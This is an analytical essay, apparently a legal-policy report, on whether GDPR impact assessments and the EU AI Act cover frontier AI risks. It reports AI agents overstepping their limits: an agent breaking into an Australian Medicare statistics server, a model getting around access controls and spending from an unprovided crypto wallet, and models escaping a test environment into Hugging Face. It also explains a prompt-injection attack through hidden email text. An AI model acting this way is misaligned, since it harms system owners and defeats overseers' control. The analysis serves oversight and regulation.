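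In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns. It resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training, so its refusal to comply in Italy was probably a choice. A regulator's influence depends on how much a company wants to be in that market and whether it has an office there.

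### Private messages and AI agents

The most recent intervention concerns AI agents, which can act for a user by reading email, booking trips or answering messages. In September 2026 the Irish regulator was expecting more cases about them, Woollacott reported. X had been training AI models on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. By 17 November it had suspended the use of that information at the Irish regulator's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relies on reporting by POLITICO.

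On 4 December the Data Protection Commission disclosed that the problem was wider. For several weeks it had been in talks with a number of global technology companies about agents and similar personalised tools. Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data that these tools extracted from private message services. After what the *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) calls extensive engagement, those companies clearly committed not to train on private communications.

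The regulator's main concern is how much data an agent can access. Someone who connects an agent to their inbox gives it years of correspondence, including emails from people who have never heard of the agent. Suppose the nurse in Lyon emails a friend about her quarrel at work, and the friend's agent reads the message to draft a reply. The nurse didn't choose to use the agent, and she has no reason to visit the company's website and object.

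The regulator called training on such messages a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and said it does not comply with the GDPR. This is firmer than its usual position on AI training, which depends on balancing interests case by case. It gave no detailed legal reasoning, but the nurse's situation suggests two possible reasons. Her friend's consent can't cover her, and she could hardly expect an AI company to learn from a private email.

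The companies have made fewer commitments on special category data. The regulator is also worried about agents that connect to health apps and other services with sensitive information. It told the companies that they must comply fully with the GDPR to train on such data, and several agreed not to use the data. Talks on this and other issues continue.

The statement covers only training. The regulator and its counterparts in other countries are still assessing what else agents do with people's data, so an agent may still read the nurse's email to help her friend, as long as the company doesn't train on it. The regulator also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, but of the two, only the friend can use that advice.

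Neither the regulator nor Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* names the companies that made the pledge. Without names, users can't check whether their agent's maker has made the commitment, and journalists can't hold anyone to it. The regulator has promised to see that the companies keep their word and to take further action if necessary, but it will depend heavily on what the companies tell it, which can be wrong. For example, TikTok maintained during a formal Irish inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there.

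This is still the clearest example of a regulator stopping a harmful use of data before it began, at least for the companies that had only planned it. If those companies keep their commitments, the messages will never enter their training sets, and nobody will have to work out how to remove them from a model. The regulator did not mention impact assessments. A company planning to train on private messages would almost certainly have needed one, but there is no public record of whether any of these companies had written one or rated the risk as high.

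### Acting before launch and after it

| Case | When the regulator stepped in | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Before the EU launch | Changed information and user controls | Launched a month later |
| PaLM 2, 2024 | After release | Nothing publicly known | Inquiry open |
| My AI, 2023–24 | After launch | Rewrote its assessment and notice, gave parents a switch | Closed without penalty |
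| Grok's training, 2024 | Three months into training | Gave up the disputed posts | Court case ended, later inquiry open |
| Grok's images, 2026 | After the harm | Restricted image editing | Irish inquiry open |
| Replika, 2023–25 | After launch | Added an age check and a new notice | €5 million fine |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | After launch | Refused to comply in Italy | Barred from processing Italians' data |
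| AI agents, 2026 | Before training, for companies that had only planned it | Dropped plans to train on private messages | Talks continuing |

The early successes came from informal talks, as did Meta's pause in 2024. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also held informal talks with LinkedIn about its AI training plan, which the regulator examined for months. It reviewed the company's data protection documents in detail before making recommendations, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). So paperwork can matter in informal talks even if the regulator never rules on it.

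My AI is the only one of these products publicly known to have changed because a regulator formally judged its impact assessment, and it had been on the market for months by then. None of the companies is known to have consulted a regulator under Article 36 because its own assessment showed a high remaining risk. The public cases may understate what assessments achieve, because they are mostly ones in which something went wrong. If an engineer at Google or Snap drops a feature after completing an assessment, no regulator or journalist hears of it.

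Talks also work best with companies that want a good relationship with the regulator. Google, Meta and LinkedIn have large offices in Dublin and will need to bring many more products to the Irish regulator. X also has an Irish office, but it went ahead during the talks, and only a court application stopped it. That application probably made later talks more effective, since other companies could see that the regulator would go to court. DeepSeek and Luka had no lead regulator to talk to, and the Garante had to act after people had already installed their apps.

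The Cross-Border Data Forum credits informal talks with real changes, but points out that only formal decisions set precedents and show the rest of the market what the rules are. In the agents case, a small developer that was not in the talks knows that Ireland's regulator considers training on private messages unlawful, but it can't read the reasoning, find out what the larger companies promised, or see whether a court would agree.

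Outsiders know about Snap's mistaken "high" rating only because the ICO published a partly redacted decision of about 60 pages. The assessments themselves remain private. No comparable document exists for Bard, Grok's image editing or the companies that wanted to train on people's messages.

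## Which frontier risks does the trigger reach?

In most of the cases above, the harm reached people through information about them, such as a teenager's messages, a photograph or a private email. Frontier risks often harm people in other ways. If a model helps someone shut down a water company's pumps, households lose their water whether or not their names appear in the project.

A project requires an impact assessment under the GDPR if it processes personal data and is likely to create a high risk. How much the GDPR can do about such risks depends on whether a project meets that test and whether the assessment must address the danger. These questions need separate answers because a company could carefully assess a dangerous model without mentioning what makes it dangerous.

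### Where the personal data are

Suppose the Dublin company has become a frontier developer and plans six projects. It will pretrain a new model on web text and build a separate model that designs biological sequences. It will train the first model further on generated code and mathematics, then test it for dangerous capabilities before release. It will also use AI agents for research inside the company, and sell the public an agent that can read and send email.

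The pretraining run easily meets the trigger, since a web crawl meets at least two of the nine criteria for high risk even on the most lenient count. But the company has to do the assessment before its first download, when there is no model to test. It can use smaller models to estimate how well the new one will predict text, but it will find it much harder to tell whether the new one will be able to find flaws in banking software. The company must review the assessment if the risk changes, but a new ability prompts a review only if it counts as a change in the kind of risk the assessment covers.

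The biological model learns from the genomes of bacteria, plants and viruses, and from protein structures. A virus's genome is not information about a person. The EDPB's opinion on AI models wouldn't cover this model, because it deals only with models trained on personal data.

The files that hold the genomes can contain personal data. Public records of viral genomes usually name the scientists who submitted them, and some give the age, sex and region of the patient who provided the sample. In a thinly populated region, those details might be enough to identify the patient, and an infection is health data. If the company downloads such records and keeps only the sequences, it has still briefly processed personal data. But it can avoid the patient details by downloading the sequences alone, and a list of scientists' names hardly creates a high risk. The project therefore probably needs no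 assessment, even though a model that can redesign a virus is what people who worry about biological attacks have in mind.

The company would need to do an assessment if it added the genomes of many identifiable human donors, perhaps to predict inherited diseases. Genetic data are special category data, and processing them on a large scale always requires an assessment. The donors would have good reason to want one, but their genomes might add little to the model's ability to design a virus.

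As with the maths run discussed earlier, whether the GDPR applies to the further training depends mostly on whether the weights contain personal data. Code adds a small complication because programmers often put their names and email addresses at the top of files, and a model that generates practice problems may reproduce these from its training data. A filter can remove most of them. If the filter works and the weights are anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the run, even if this run makes the model good at breaking into computers.

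### Does running a model process the data inside it?

In a dangerous-capability test, staff try to get a model to do something harmful under controlled conditions, such as breaking into a server set up as a target or correcting the mistakes in a protocol for growing a virus. Some tests involve volunteers, for example to find out whether beginners do better at a laboratory puzzle with the model's help, and the company then processes the volunteers' names and scores. But in the server test the users and passwords are invented, so the only personal data are whatever the model has kept from its training.

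Suppose the model has memorised part of the nurse's post and so isn't anonymous. A tester asks for a way into the dummy server, and the model produces forty lines of code. It's not obvious that the company processed the nurse's data by generating that code.

The GDPR's definition of processing includes any use of personal data, so it is broad enough to cover running a model on an unrelated prompt. To produce each word, the computer multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the model's weights. If traces of a nurse's post are spread across those weights, the computer uses them even when it answers a question about servers. The EDPB appears to take this view. In two of its three scenarios about unlawfully trained models, the model retains personal data, and a company then processes those data "in the context of the deployment of the model".

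A developer could object that nobody looked up the nurse and the model's output contained nothing about her, just as someone who borrows a cookery book from a library hasn't consulted the parish registers kept there. The objection has some appeal, but a neural network, unlike a library, doesn't store its texts separately.

Storing the nurse's data in the weights is also processing, so the dispute about running the model affects only whether the test is a new use that might need its own assessment or part of processing that the company has already assessed.

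The company has a better argument for keeping the test outside the GDPR, which is that the model is anonymous. The EDPB accepts that an internal model may be anonymous even when a public one isn't, and this model is unreleased and available only to thirty testers. The GDPR might therefore apply to it only from release. That would weaken the GDPR as a safety check, because it would miss the period when a company can still act on what it learns. Someone could also steal the model before release, or it could do damage during the test.

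If every test fired the trigger, a company would have to write a new assessment each time, which would also give it a reason to test less often for danger. It could reduce the burden by assessing a series of similar tests together.

### Agents inside and outside the company

The company's research agents read code, plan experiments, start training runs and report the results. The project processes personal data because the agents come across small amounts of it all day, such as the engineer's name beside each code change or a message saying that somebody is off sick. If the agents also summarise what each employee did that week, the company is systematically monitoring its staff, who count as vulnerable, and it should do an assessment. Without those summaries, the company could argue either that it needs an assessment or that it doesn't.

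That assessment would rightly ask whether a manager could use the agents' logs to decide whom to dismiss. Safety researchers worry that the agents might weaken the controls on them, copy the model to another computer, or help build stronger models faster than anyone can check them. Replacing every name in the company's code and messages with a number would help protect its staff's privacy, but it wouldn't make the agents any easier to control.

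The public email agent triggers a review by almost any measure, because it uses a fairly new technique on private messages from a large number of people, many of whom never chose to deal with it. Privacy and safety concerns also overlap more in this project than in any of the others.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. For example, an attacker could send an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the AI agent that reads it to forward the past year's messages to another address. A data protection officer would treat this as a security risk to personal data, and a safety researcher would treat it as a failure to control an agent. Both could find the problem with the same tests and reduce it with the same measures, such as making the agent ask the user before it sends anything. The two concerns don't overlap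 completely, because an attacker who hijacked a million agents could also use them to flood a bank's website with requests without leaking anyone's emails.

### The argument for a wide assessment

Whether an assessment has to go beyond privacy depends on how one reads Article 35 of the GDPR. Under its first paragraph, the test is whether the processing would probably put the rights and freedoms of "natural persons" at high risk. The term means human beings rather than companies. The GDPR uses the narrower term "data subject" throughout, so its drafters could have used it here. On the wide reading, "natural persons" includes everyone in the households without water, so a developer whose processing puts them at high risk has to assess that risk even though it holds no information about them.

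Other parts of the GDPR lend some support. Its preamble lists physical damage among the risks of processing, along with financial loss and damage to reputation. Regulators have long considered rights other than privacy, and the CNIL also considers harm to people whose data was never in the training set.

The EDPB's opinion comes closest to frontier risks in two paragraphs. Paragraph 80 describes how AI models can endanger fundamental rights. It starts with familiar examples, such as a model that screens job applications or recommends harmful content to vulnerable people. It then adds risks to people's safety, such as "where the AI model is used with malicious intent", and to their physical and mental integrity.

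Paragraph 90 turns to prevention. Regulators may consider whether a developer has taken measures against misuse, which for a model with many possible uses can include limiting harmful practices as far as possible. The board's examples are:

- deepfakes
- chatbots used for disinformation, phishing and other fraud
- manipulative AI systems and agents, particularly ones that seem human or mislead people

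A developer reading these paragraphs together with Article 35(1) might well conclude that its assessment should cover much of what a safety team tests for. The list doesn't include pathogens or attacks on power grids, but its entries are only examples.

### The argument for a narrow one

On the narrow reading, the trigger covers only risks that result from processing personal data. Article 35(1) applies where a type of processing is likely to "result in" a high risk, and the GDPR covers only the processing of personal data. If the Dublin company replaced every name and identifying detail in its crawl with invented ones before training, the nurse would be safe from leaks. But the model could still write an exploit, because it would have learned how from manuals, source code and reports on old security flaws. If that risk is equally high without personal data, it's hard to say that processing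 personal data caused it.

The rest of Article 35 mostly fits this reading. Paragraph 1 itself requires the controller to assess the impact of its processing "on the protection of personal data". Paragraph 7, which sets out the minimum contents of the assessment, requires the controller to assess the risks to data subjects. It mentions "other persons concerned" only in connection with safeguards, for which the controller must take their legitimate interests into account.

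The two paragraphs in the EDPB's opinion are also weaker support than they first appear, because both belong to the balancing test for legitimate interest, which concerns data subjects. Paragraph 90 is about how likely the consequences for those people are. The opinion's passing mentions of impact assessments are also inconsistent, since paragraph 17 refers to a high risk to natural persons while paragraph 56 refers to a high risk to data subjects.

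The EDPB's draft template uses the narrower term in every table of risks. The tables cover risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects when the processing goes as planned, when something goes wrong, and after the controller has added safeguards. But the box on proportionality covers benefits to data subjects "and collectively". A developer that followed the form literally could therefore count new medicines as a benefit to the public but leave out the risk to the public from a new weapon. This mismatch is probably a drafting accident, but it would be a bad basis for deciding whether to build a model.

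### Which reading fits the law better?

Anyone who defends the narrow reading still has to explain why the drafters wrote "natural persons". The drafters may have chosen that term because processing one person's data can harm another. Suppose a company uses residents' unpaid bills to publish a map of streets with bad payers. A woman on one of those streets may be unable to sell her house, even though she has never owed anyone money and the company has no data about her. Article 35(1) should count that harm, and a rule limited to data subjects might miss it.

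The thought experiment about removing names also has limits. The company did train on personal data, and the law concerns the processing it plans, not an alternative project without that data. A model trained without names could also write a persuasive phishing email, so using the experiment as the only test would exclude phishing, one of the board's own examples.

The causal link requires the harm to come through the data, as a hospital example shows. Before an operation, staff record the patient's name, blood group and allergies. If someone confuses two records, the patient may get the wrong blood and die, and the hospital's data protection assessment should cover that risk. The surgeon's hand might also slip, but nobody expects the assessment to cover surgical technique, even though the operation couldn't have gone ahead without the records.

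Under this test, an AI harm belongs in the assessment if it depends on information about people that the model holds, receives or produces. A phishing email that mentions the nurse's quarrel with her employer qualifies, and a fake picture of her does too. An agent also qualifies if it works out from a man's messages that he is lonely and uses this to keep him talking. These cases resemble the examples in paragraph 90, which suggests that the test is close to what the EDPB had in mind.

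The trigger can apply even if the victim's data was not in the training data. A fraudster who types a stranger's name into a chatbot makes that stranger a data subject, and under the opinion, regulators should consider the risks both to people in the training data and to people whose data the model processes in use. But help with a pathogen does not meet the personal-data test, and neither does a flaw in the software that controls the pumps.

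The narrow reading is therefore better, as long as it includes physical harm that comes through personal data. A regulator can still ask a developer about other dangers, and a company that wants a good relationship with the regulator will probably answer. If the company refused, the regulator would struggle to defend a fine.

| Project | Does the trigger fire? | Main frontier danger | Covered on the narrow reading? | Covered on the wide reading? |
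|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | Yes | Help with cyber or biological attacks | Only misuse that depends on information about people | Yes, but before anyone can test the model |
| Biological design model | Probably not | Design of dangerous viruses | No | Only if stray personal data in the files are enough |
| Further training on code and maths | Only if the weights contain personal data, and perhaps only for an update | Greater ability to break into computers | No | Yes, if the trigger fires |
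| Dangerous-capability test | Doubtful, especially for an internal model | Damage during the test, or misuse of what it reveals | Only if the model might reach real people's data | Yes, if the trigger fires |
| Research agents | Depends mainly on whether they monitor staff | Agents that escape control or speed up development | No, only effects on staff and other people in the files | Yes, if the trigger fires |
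| Public email agent | Yes | Hijacked or manipulative agents | Mostly | Yes |

The wide reading, which counts any danger to human beings, could make the treatment of the biological model depend on an irrelevant detail. The scientists' names in the virus files might be enough to require an assessment, because the company would be processing personal data for a project that puts people at high risk. If it downloaded the same genomes without the names, it would need no assessment, even though the model would be equally dangerous.

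### An agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and had the task of researching medical spending. It turned to the Medicare site after trying and failing to get non-public data from a health research institute.

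The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or login details.

The government gave a similar account. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no one was believed to have accessed personal information at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the next day his deputy, Richard Marles, described the data as aggregated medical statistics and said that the agent had accessed no individual's medical data. Marles called the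 impact relatively minor but the breach utterly unacceptable.

Suppose the Dublin company's agent did the same to a European health ministry. The company had asked for spending totals, which aren't personal data. Before the run, the trigger would have fired only because of personal data in the weights or in other material the company expected the agent to come across. The company could easily have decided it didn't need an assessment. If it had done one, a careful assessor might have asked what the agent could reach on the internet, thought of patient records, and had the company run the test without a live connection.

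That would have prevented the breach, although no patient records were involved. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). A privacy assessment can therefore reduce a danger it wasn't written to address. But this only works if somebody has a reason to write one, and if the agent could reach personal data by the same route as everything else.

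The delay in reporting supports the same conclusion. Information Age's timeline shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline would not have helped if the breach had happened in Europe. It applies only to breaches of personal data, and it binds the organisation responsible for the data, which in this case didn't know anything had happened.

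Other incidents show that an agent can exceed its instructions without revealing anything about anyone. Forlini reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, a model got around access controls to download 24 years of data on hospital beds. A count of beds is not information about a patient. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. A wallet can be personal data if someone can trace its owner, but spending money without permission would be just as worrying if the wallet belonged to a company.

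Whether the Medicare server held patient records was a matter of luck. If it had, the breach would have been far worse for the patients and would have raised obvious questions under a law like the GDPR, but it would have been about equally strong evidence that OpenAI couldn't keep an agent within its instructions.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Now suppose the Dublin company, while testing an unreleased model, discovers mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The company tells the government first, and keeps its method and the names of the affected algorithms secret.

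A model can look for weaknesses of this kind using published mathematics and descriptions of algorithms, with no information about living people beyond the names in the bibliography. Under the GDPR, this work would activate the trigger only if the model's weights contained personal data. The assessment would then concern the people in the training data, but using the model for mathematics doesn't increase their risk of a leak.

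The result is dangerous because cryptography protects medical records, bank transfers and private messages, and the GDPR names encryption as a way to keep personal data secure. If an attacker could use the weaknesses, the loss of privacy might be greater than from any leak of a model's training data so far. But the developer would not have caused that loss by processing the victims' data, so on the narrow reading its assessment need not cover it. On the wide reading, an assessor would still have had to predict a discovery that nobody had made yet.

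The GDPR does apply to organisations that use the affected algorithms to protect personal data. A hospital that relies on one must keep its patients' data secure and review its impact assessment if the risk changes, but it can do little about the algorithm until someone tells it which one is affected. So the law could eventually require thousands of organisations to respond to the discovery without requiring a review of the project that produced it. The Dublin company didn't need a data protection rule to see that it should call the government, but a less careful developer with the same result might not call.

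### Why the condition can't rank models

Nearly every large language model trained on web text meets the personal data condition. GPT-2 met it in 2019, and the strongest models of 2026 meet it too, so the condition is of very little use for identifying which models could help someone attack a hospital's network.

Knowing which models process personal data does little to help a regulator find the dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 200 models in a year and four are seriously dangerous. Of the 200, 195 process personal data, including three of the dangerous ones. The fourth is a biological model trained on viruses. A regulator that picks one of the 200 at random has a 2% chance of picking a dangerous one. If it picks only from those that process personal data, the chance falls to 3 in 195, or about 1.5%, so the condition makes the search slightly worse. If a test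 of the models' abilities instead flags ten of the 200, including the same three, the chance among those ten is 30%. This is why the EU's separate duties for the most capable models rest on a different condition.

The criteria for high risk separate some projects from others, but they don't reliably track how dangerous a model is. A larger crawl often produces a more capable model, so the danger may rise for a while with the number of people in the data. But once a developer has copied most of the useful public web, its next model can be much stronger without using data about many more people. If the improvement comes from generated code and mathematics, the added training may meet none of the criteria.

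A small model that a clinic trains on ten thousand patients' letters, with no filter on its answers, may be more likely to reveal a diagnosis than a frontier model with good filters. The patients would want a regulator to review the small model first, which is the right order for a privacy law, but someone worried about cyberattacks would want the frontier model reviewed first and might leave the clinic's model out altogether.

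## Combining privacy review with safety review

An impact assessment can cover data leaks thoroughly without addressing cyberattacks. A legislator who wants both examined can widen the assessment or create a second review. The EU has mostly created separate reviews. Its AI Act requires some organisations to assess how the AI systems they use affect fundamental rights, and it gives developers of the most capable models separate safety duties. Both requirements apply whether or not personal data is involved. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, attributes this difference from the GDPR to the AI Act being a product safety law with some concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR starts from those rights.

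### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Suppose the hospital in Ghent buys a system, built on the Dublin company's model, that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the listed systems. The same duty applies to any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

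The hospital has to set out:

- how it will use the system in its own work
- for how long and how often
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- how it could harm them
- how staff will supervise it
- what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

Much of this would also appear in a good data protection impact assessment. But the third item refers to "natural persons and groups", so this assessment can't cover only data subjects, as some argue a data protection impact assessment may. If a city uses AI to decide which families lose a housing benefit, it must consider the children in those families even if the system holds no data about them.

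The hospital assesses its own project and then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products under the AI Act. This is more than the GDPR requires, since a controller doesn't have to send an ordinary impact assessment to a regulator. But the hospital doesn't have to wait for an answer, and Article 27 gives the authority no power to refuse the project. To stop it, the authority would have to use its general powers over unsafe or unlawful AI systems.

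Under the original Article 27, the new assessment was to "complement" the data protection one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the hospital refer to or copy in sections of its data protection assessment. It also postponed Article 27 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A public authority may have longer, because systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, or by August 2030 if they are meant for public authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly give Brussels more time. That seems fair for Article 27, since cross-references will save some writing but the questions stay the same.

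The fundamental rights assessment does little about frontier risks because it covers only one organisation's use of one system. The hospital can check whether the triage tool neglects patients who speak poor Dutch, but it cannot determine whether the underlying model can hack into a bank.

### Safety duties for the most capable models

The AI Act's other review applies to the developer. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens in its training data, and by six. If the Dublin company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

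This total doesn't depend on who wrote the training text, so it would be the same if the company replaced every forum post with the same amount of synthetic text. The further training on generated maths problems also counts, even though it might not need an impact assessment, because the total required by law includes all the computation used for training.

Computation is still a proxy for danger. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation, so a model below the threshold may match an older one above it. The Commission can designate such a model itself, and it can change the threshold. These powers don't help much with the company's biological design model, since the duties cover only *general-purpose* models. A model that can only write genomes probably isn't general-purpose, however dangerous it is. Neither the personal data condition nor the computation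 condition would cover it.

Under Article 55, a developer whose model meets the condition must evaluate the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The systemic risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, also lists help with biological and chemical weapons.

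The developer again does the first review. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires the developer to divide the work among people who oversee the risk, own it, support and monitor its management, and provide assurance. Unlike a data protection regulator, the AI Office can test the model. Under Article 92 it can demand access, including to source code, and appoint outside experts. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

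The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the 2026 amendment did not postpone the duties.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk | Use of a listed high-risk system in public services, credit scoring, or life and health insurance | A general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations |
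| Main questions | Is the processing necessary and proportionate, and how could it harm people? | Whom could this use harm, and who supervises the system? | What large-scale harm could the model cause, and do the safeguards work? |
| Reviewer | The controller, and the regulator if a high risk remains | The deployer, which notifies the market surveillance authority | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses to evaluate |
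| Power to stop the project | The regulator can ban the processing | None in Article 27 itself | The Commission can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

On paper, the last column fills most of the gap that the GDPR leaves. Whether it does so in practice depends partly on staffing. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amendment requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources but does not specify a number.

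The AI Office also has to hear about a problem before it can act. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

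Models used only inside a company are another weak point. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, the rules cover models used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. The Dublin company's research agents could be covered if they help build the chatbot it sells, though the company would no doubt argue that they are research and so excluded.

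### One file and two decisions

Until the laws fit together better, the Dublin company has to reconcile their requirements in its own paperwork. It could keep one file for each model, used by both the privacy and safety teams, that describes the data, the training, the planned uses, the test results and any incidents. If testers hijack the email agent with a hidden instruction, that result belongs in both reviews.

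The privacy and safety decisions should stay separate. A strong filter on names may reduce the privacy risk to low while the model gets better at attacking power grids, and a combined score would hide this. Either team should be able to delay the project on privacy or safety grounds alone. The data protection officer can advise on the shared file but shouldn't be responsible for the safety risk, since the GDPR bars officers from tasks that conflict with their job.

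The company also has to coordinate the timing of the two reviews, because the data protection assessment takes place before there is a model to test. The obvious solution is to revisit the assessment at fixed points: after pretraining, after each major round of further training, and before release. The GDPR already requires a review when the risk of the processing changes, and a safety evaluation is a good way to detect such a change.

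Official guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact is late. In May 2025, MLex reported that the Commission and the data protection authorities would work on it together (*EU Commission, data regulators face uneasy collaboration on AI Act, GDPR interplay*). Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025) reported that it would be ready in early 2026 (*Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). In March 2026, an EU official told Bertuzzi (2026) that a draft would follow in the coming months (*EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). In June, Roccia still thought the final version could arrive by the end of the year (*A view from Brussels*). Neither the EDPB nor the Commission appears to have published even a draft by early December.

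By Roccia's account, the guidelines could let an organisation put the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one document. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said that anyone who needs a fundamental rights assessment most likely needs a data protection assessment too, but not necessarily the other way round. Combining them would help the hospital in Ghent, but it wouldn't settle the harder question of how far the Dublin company's data protection assessment should go into cyberattacks.

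The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to look for systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, state that a platform that finds such risks will probably have to do a data protection impact assessment. A safety finding about an AI model could likewise trigger a privacy review, but the link would be more useful if it worked in both directions. For example, a privacy assessor who learns that an agent can reach outside servers should have to tell the safety team.

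### Should data protection regulators police AI safety?

A bolder option would be for data protection regulators to do all or much of the safety review themselves. They already supervise AI to some extent. The AI Act makes them, or the equivalent authorities for police data, responsible for certain high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and the courts. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) now describes itself as an "independent data protection and AI authority". In a July 2024 statement, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said member states should go further and put its members in charge of most of the listed high-risk systems. A year earlier, the data protection scholar Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna had argued that these authorities were already regulating generative AI in practice.

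The argument for using data protection authorities is that they already have offices in every member state, staff who have read AI companies' internal documents for years, and powers to enter premises, demand information and ban processing. By contrast, Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for market surveillance under the AI Act, though the deadline was August 2025.

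Speed is probably the strongest argument for combining the two reviews. Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT ten days after a leak, and against DeepSeek two days after writing to the company. If a new chatbot were found to be helping people stalk their former partners, a data protection regulator might be the only authority in the country able to act within three days.

The regulators' independence also matters. The GDPR forbids governments from instructing data protection regulators. The AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission, which also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry and has to negotiate trade with the United States.

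The first argument against combining the reviews is that they require different expertise. To judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would help a beginner, a safety reviewer needs virologists, a laboratory protocol to compare it with, and perhaps secret information about past weapons programmes. A data protection authority employs mostly lawyers and some technologists. It could hire the experts it needs, but so could the AI Office, and such experts are so few that authorities in twenty-seven countries would be competing for them.

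These regulators are also slow to reach final decisions, as the Irish cases on Google and ChatGPT show. If the Irish regulator also had to review pathogen risks, people with ordinary privacy complaints, such as one about a landlord's camera, would wait longer. Raposo criticizes the AI Act for overregulating and demanding too much of high-risk systems. That criticism would presumably apply with more force if companies had to satisfy a second authority on the same safety questions.

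The deepest objection is to the law itself. In *The Law of Everything* (2018), Nadezhda Purtova argued that as sensors and analysis spread, almost any information could come to count as relating to a person under the GDPR. One of her examples was weather data collected on a nightlife street in Eindhoven for a project to predict and influence visitors' behavior. If weather data can be personal data, the GDPR's demanding duties apply nearly everywhere, and Purtova predicted that nobody would be able to comply with them or enforce them properly. In 2024, she and Bryce Newell went further in *Against Data Fixation*, arguing that data are the wrong thing for such a law to regulate.

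Her warning matters here because a privacy regulator can act only where the GDPR applies. To reach the model trained on viral genomes, it would have to rely on something as incidental as a scientist's name on a file. A court that accepted this would also extend the law to many harmless projects.

The reply to Purtova is that the GDPR can cover many activities without burdening them all heavily, because many of its duties grow with the risk. The bakery that takes cake orders is covered but needs no impact assessment. Since she wrote, the Court of Justice has also narrowed the concept of personal data a little by accepting that the same file may be personal data for one organisation and not for another. These points answer her worry about bakeries better than her worry about genomes, because adjusting the duties doesn't change the fact that a virus is not a person.

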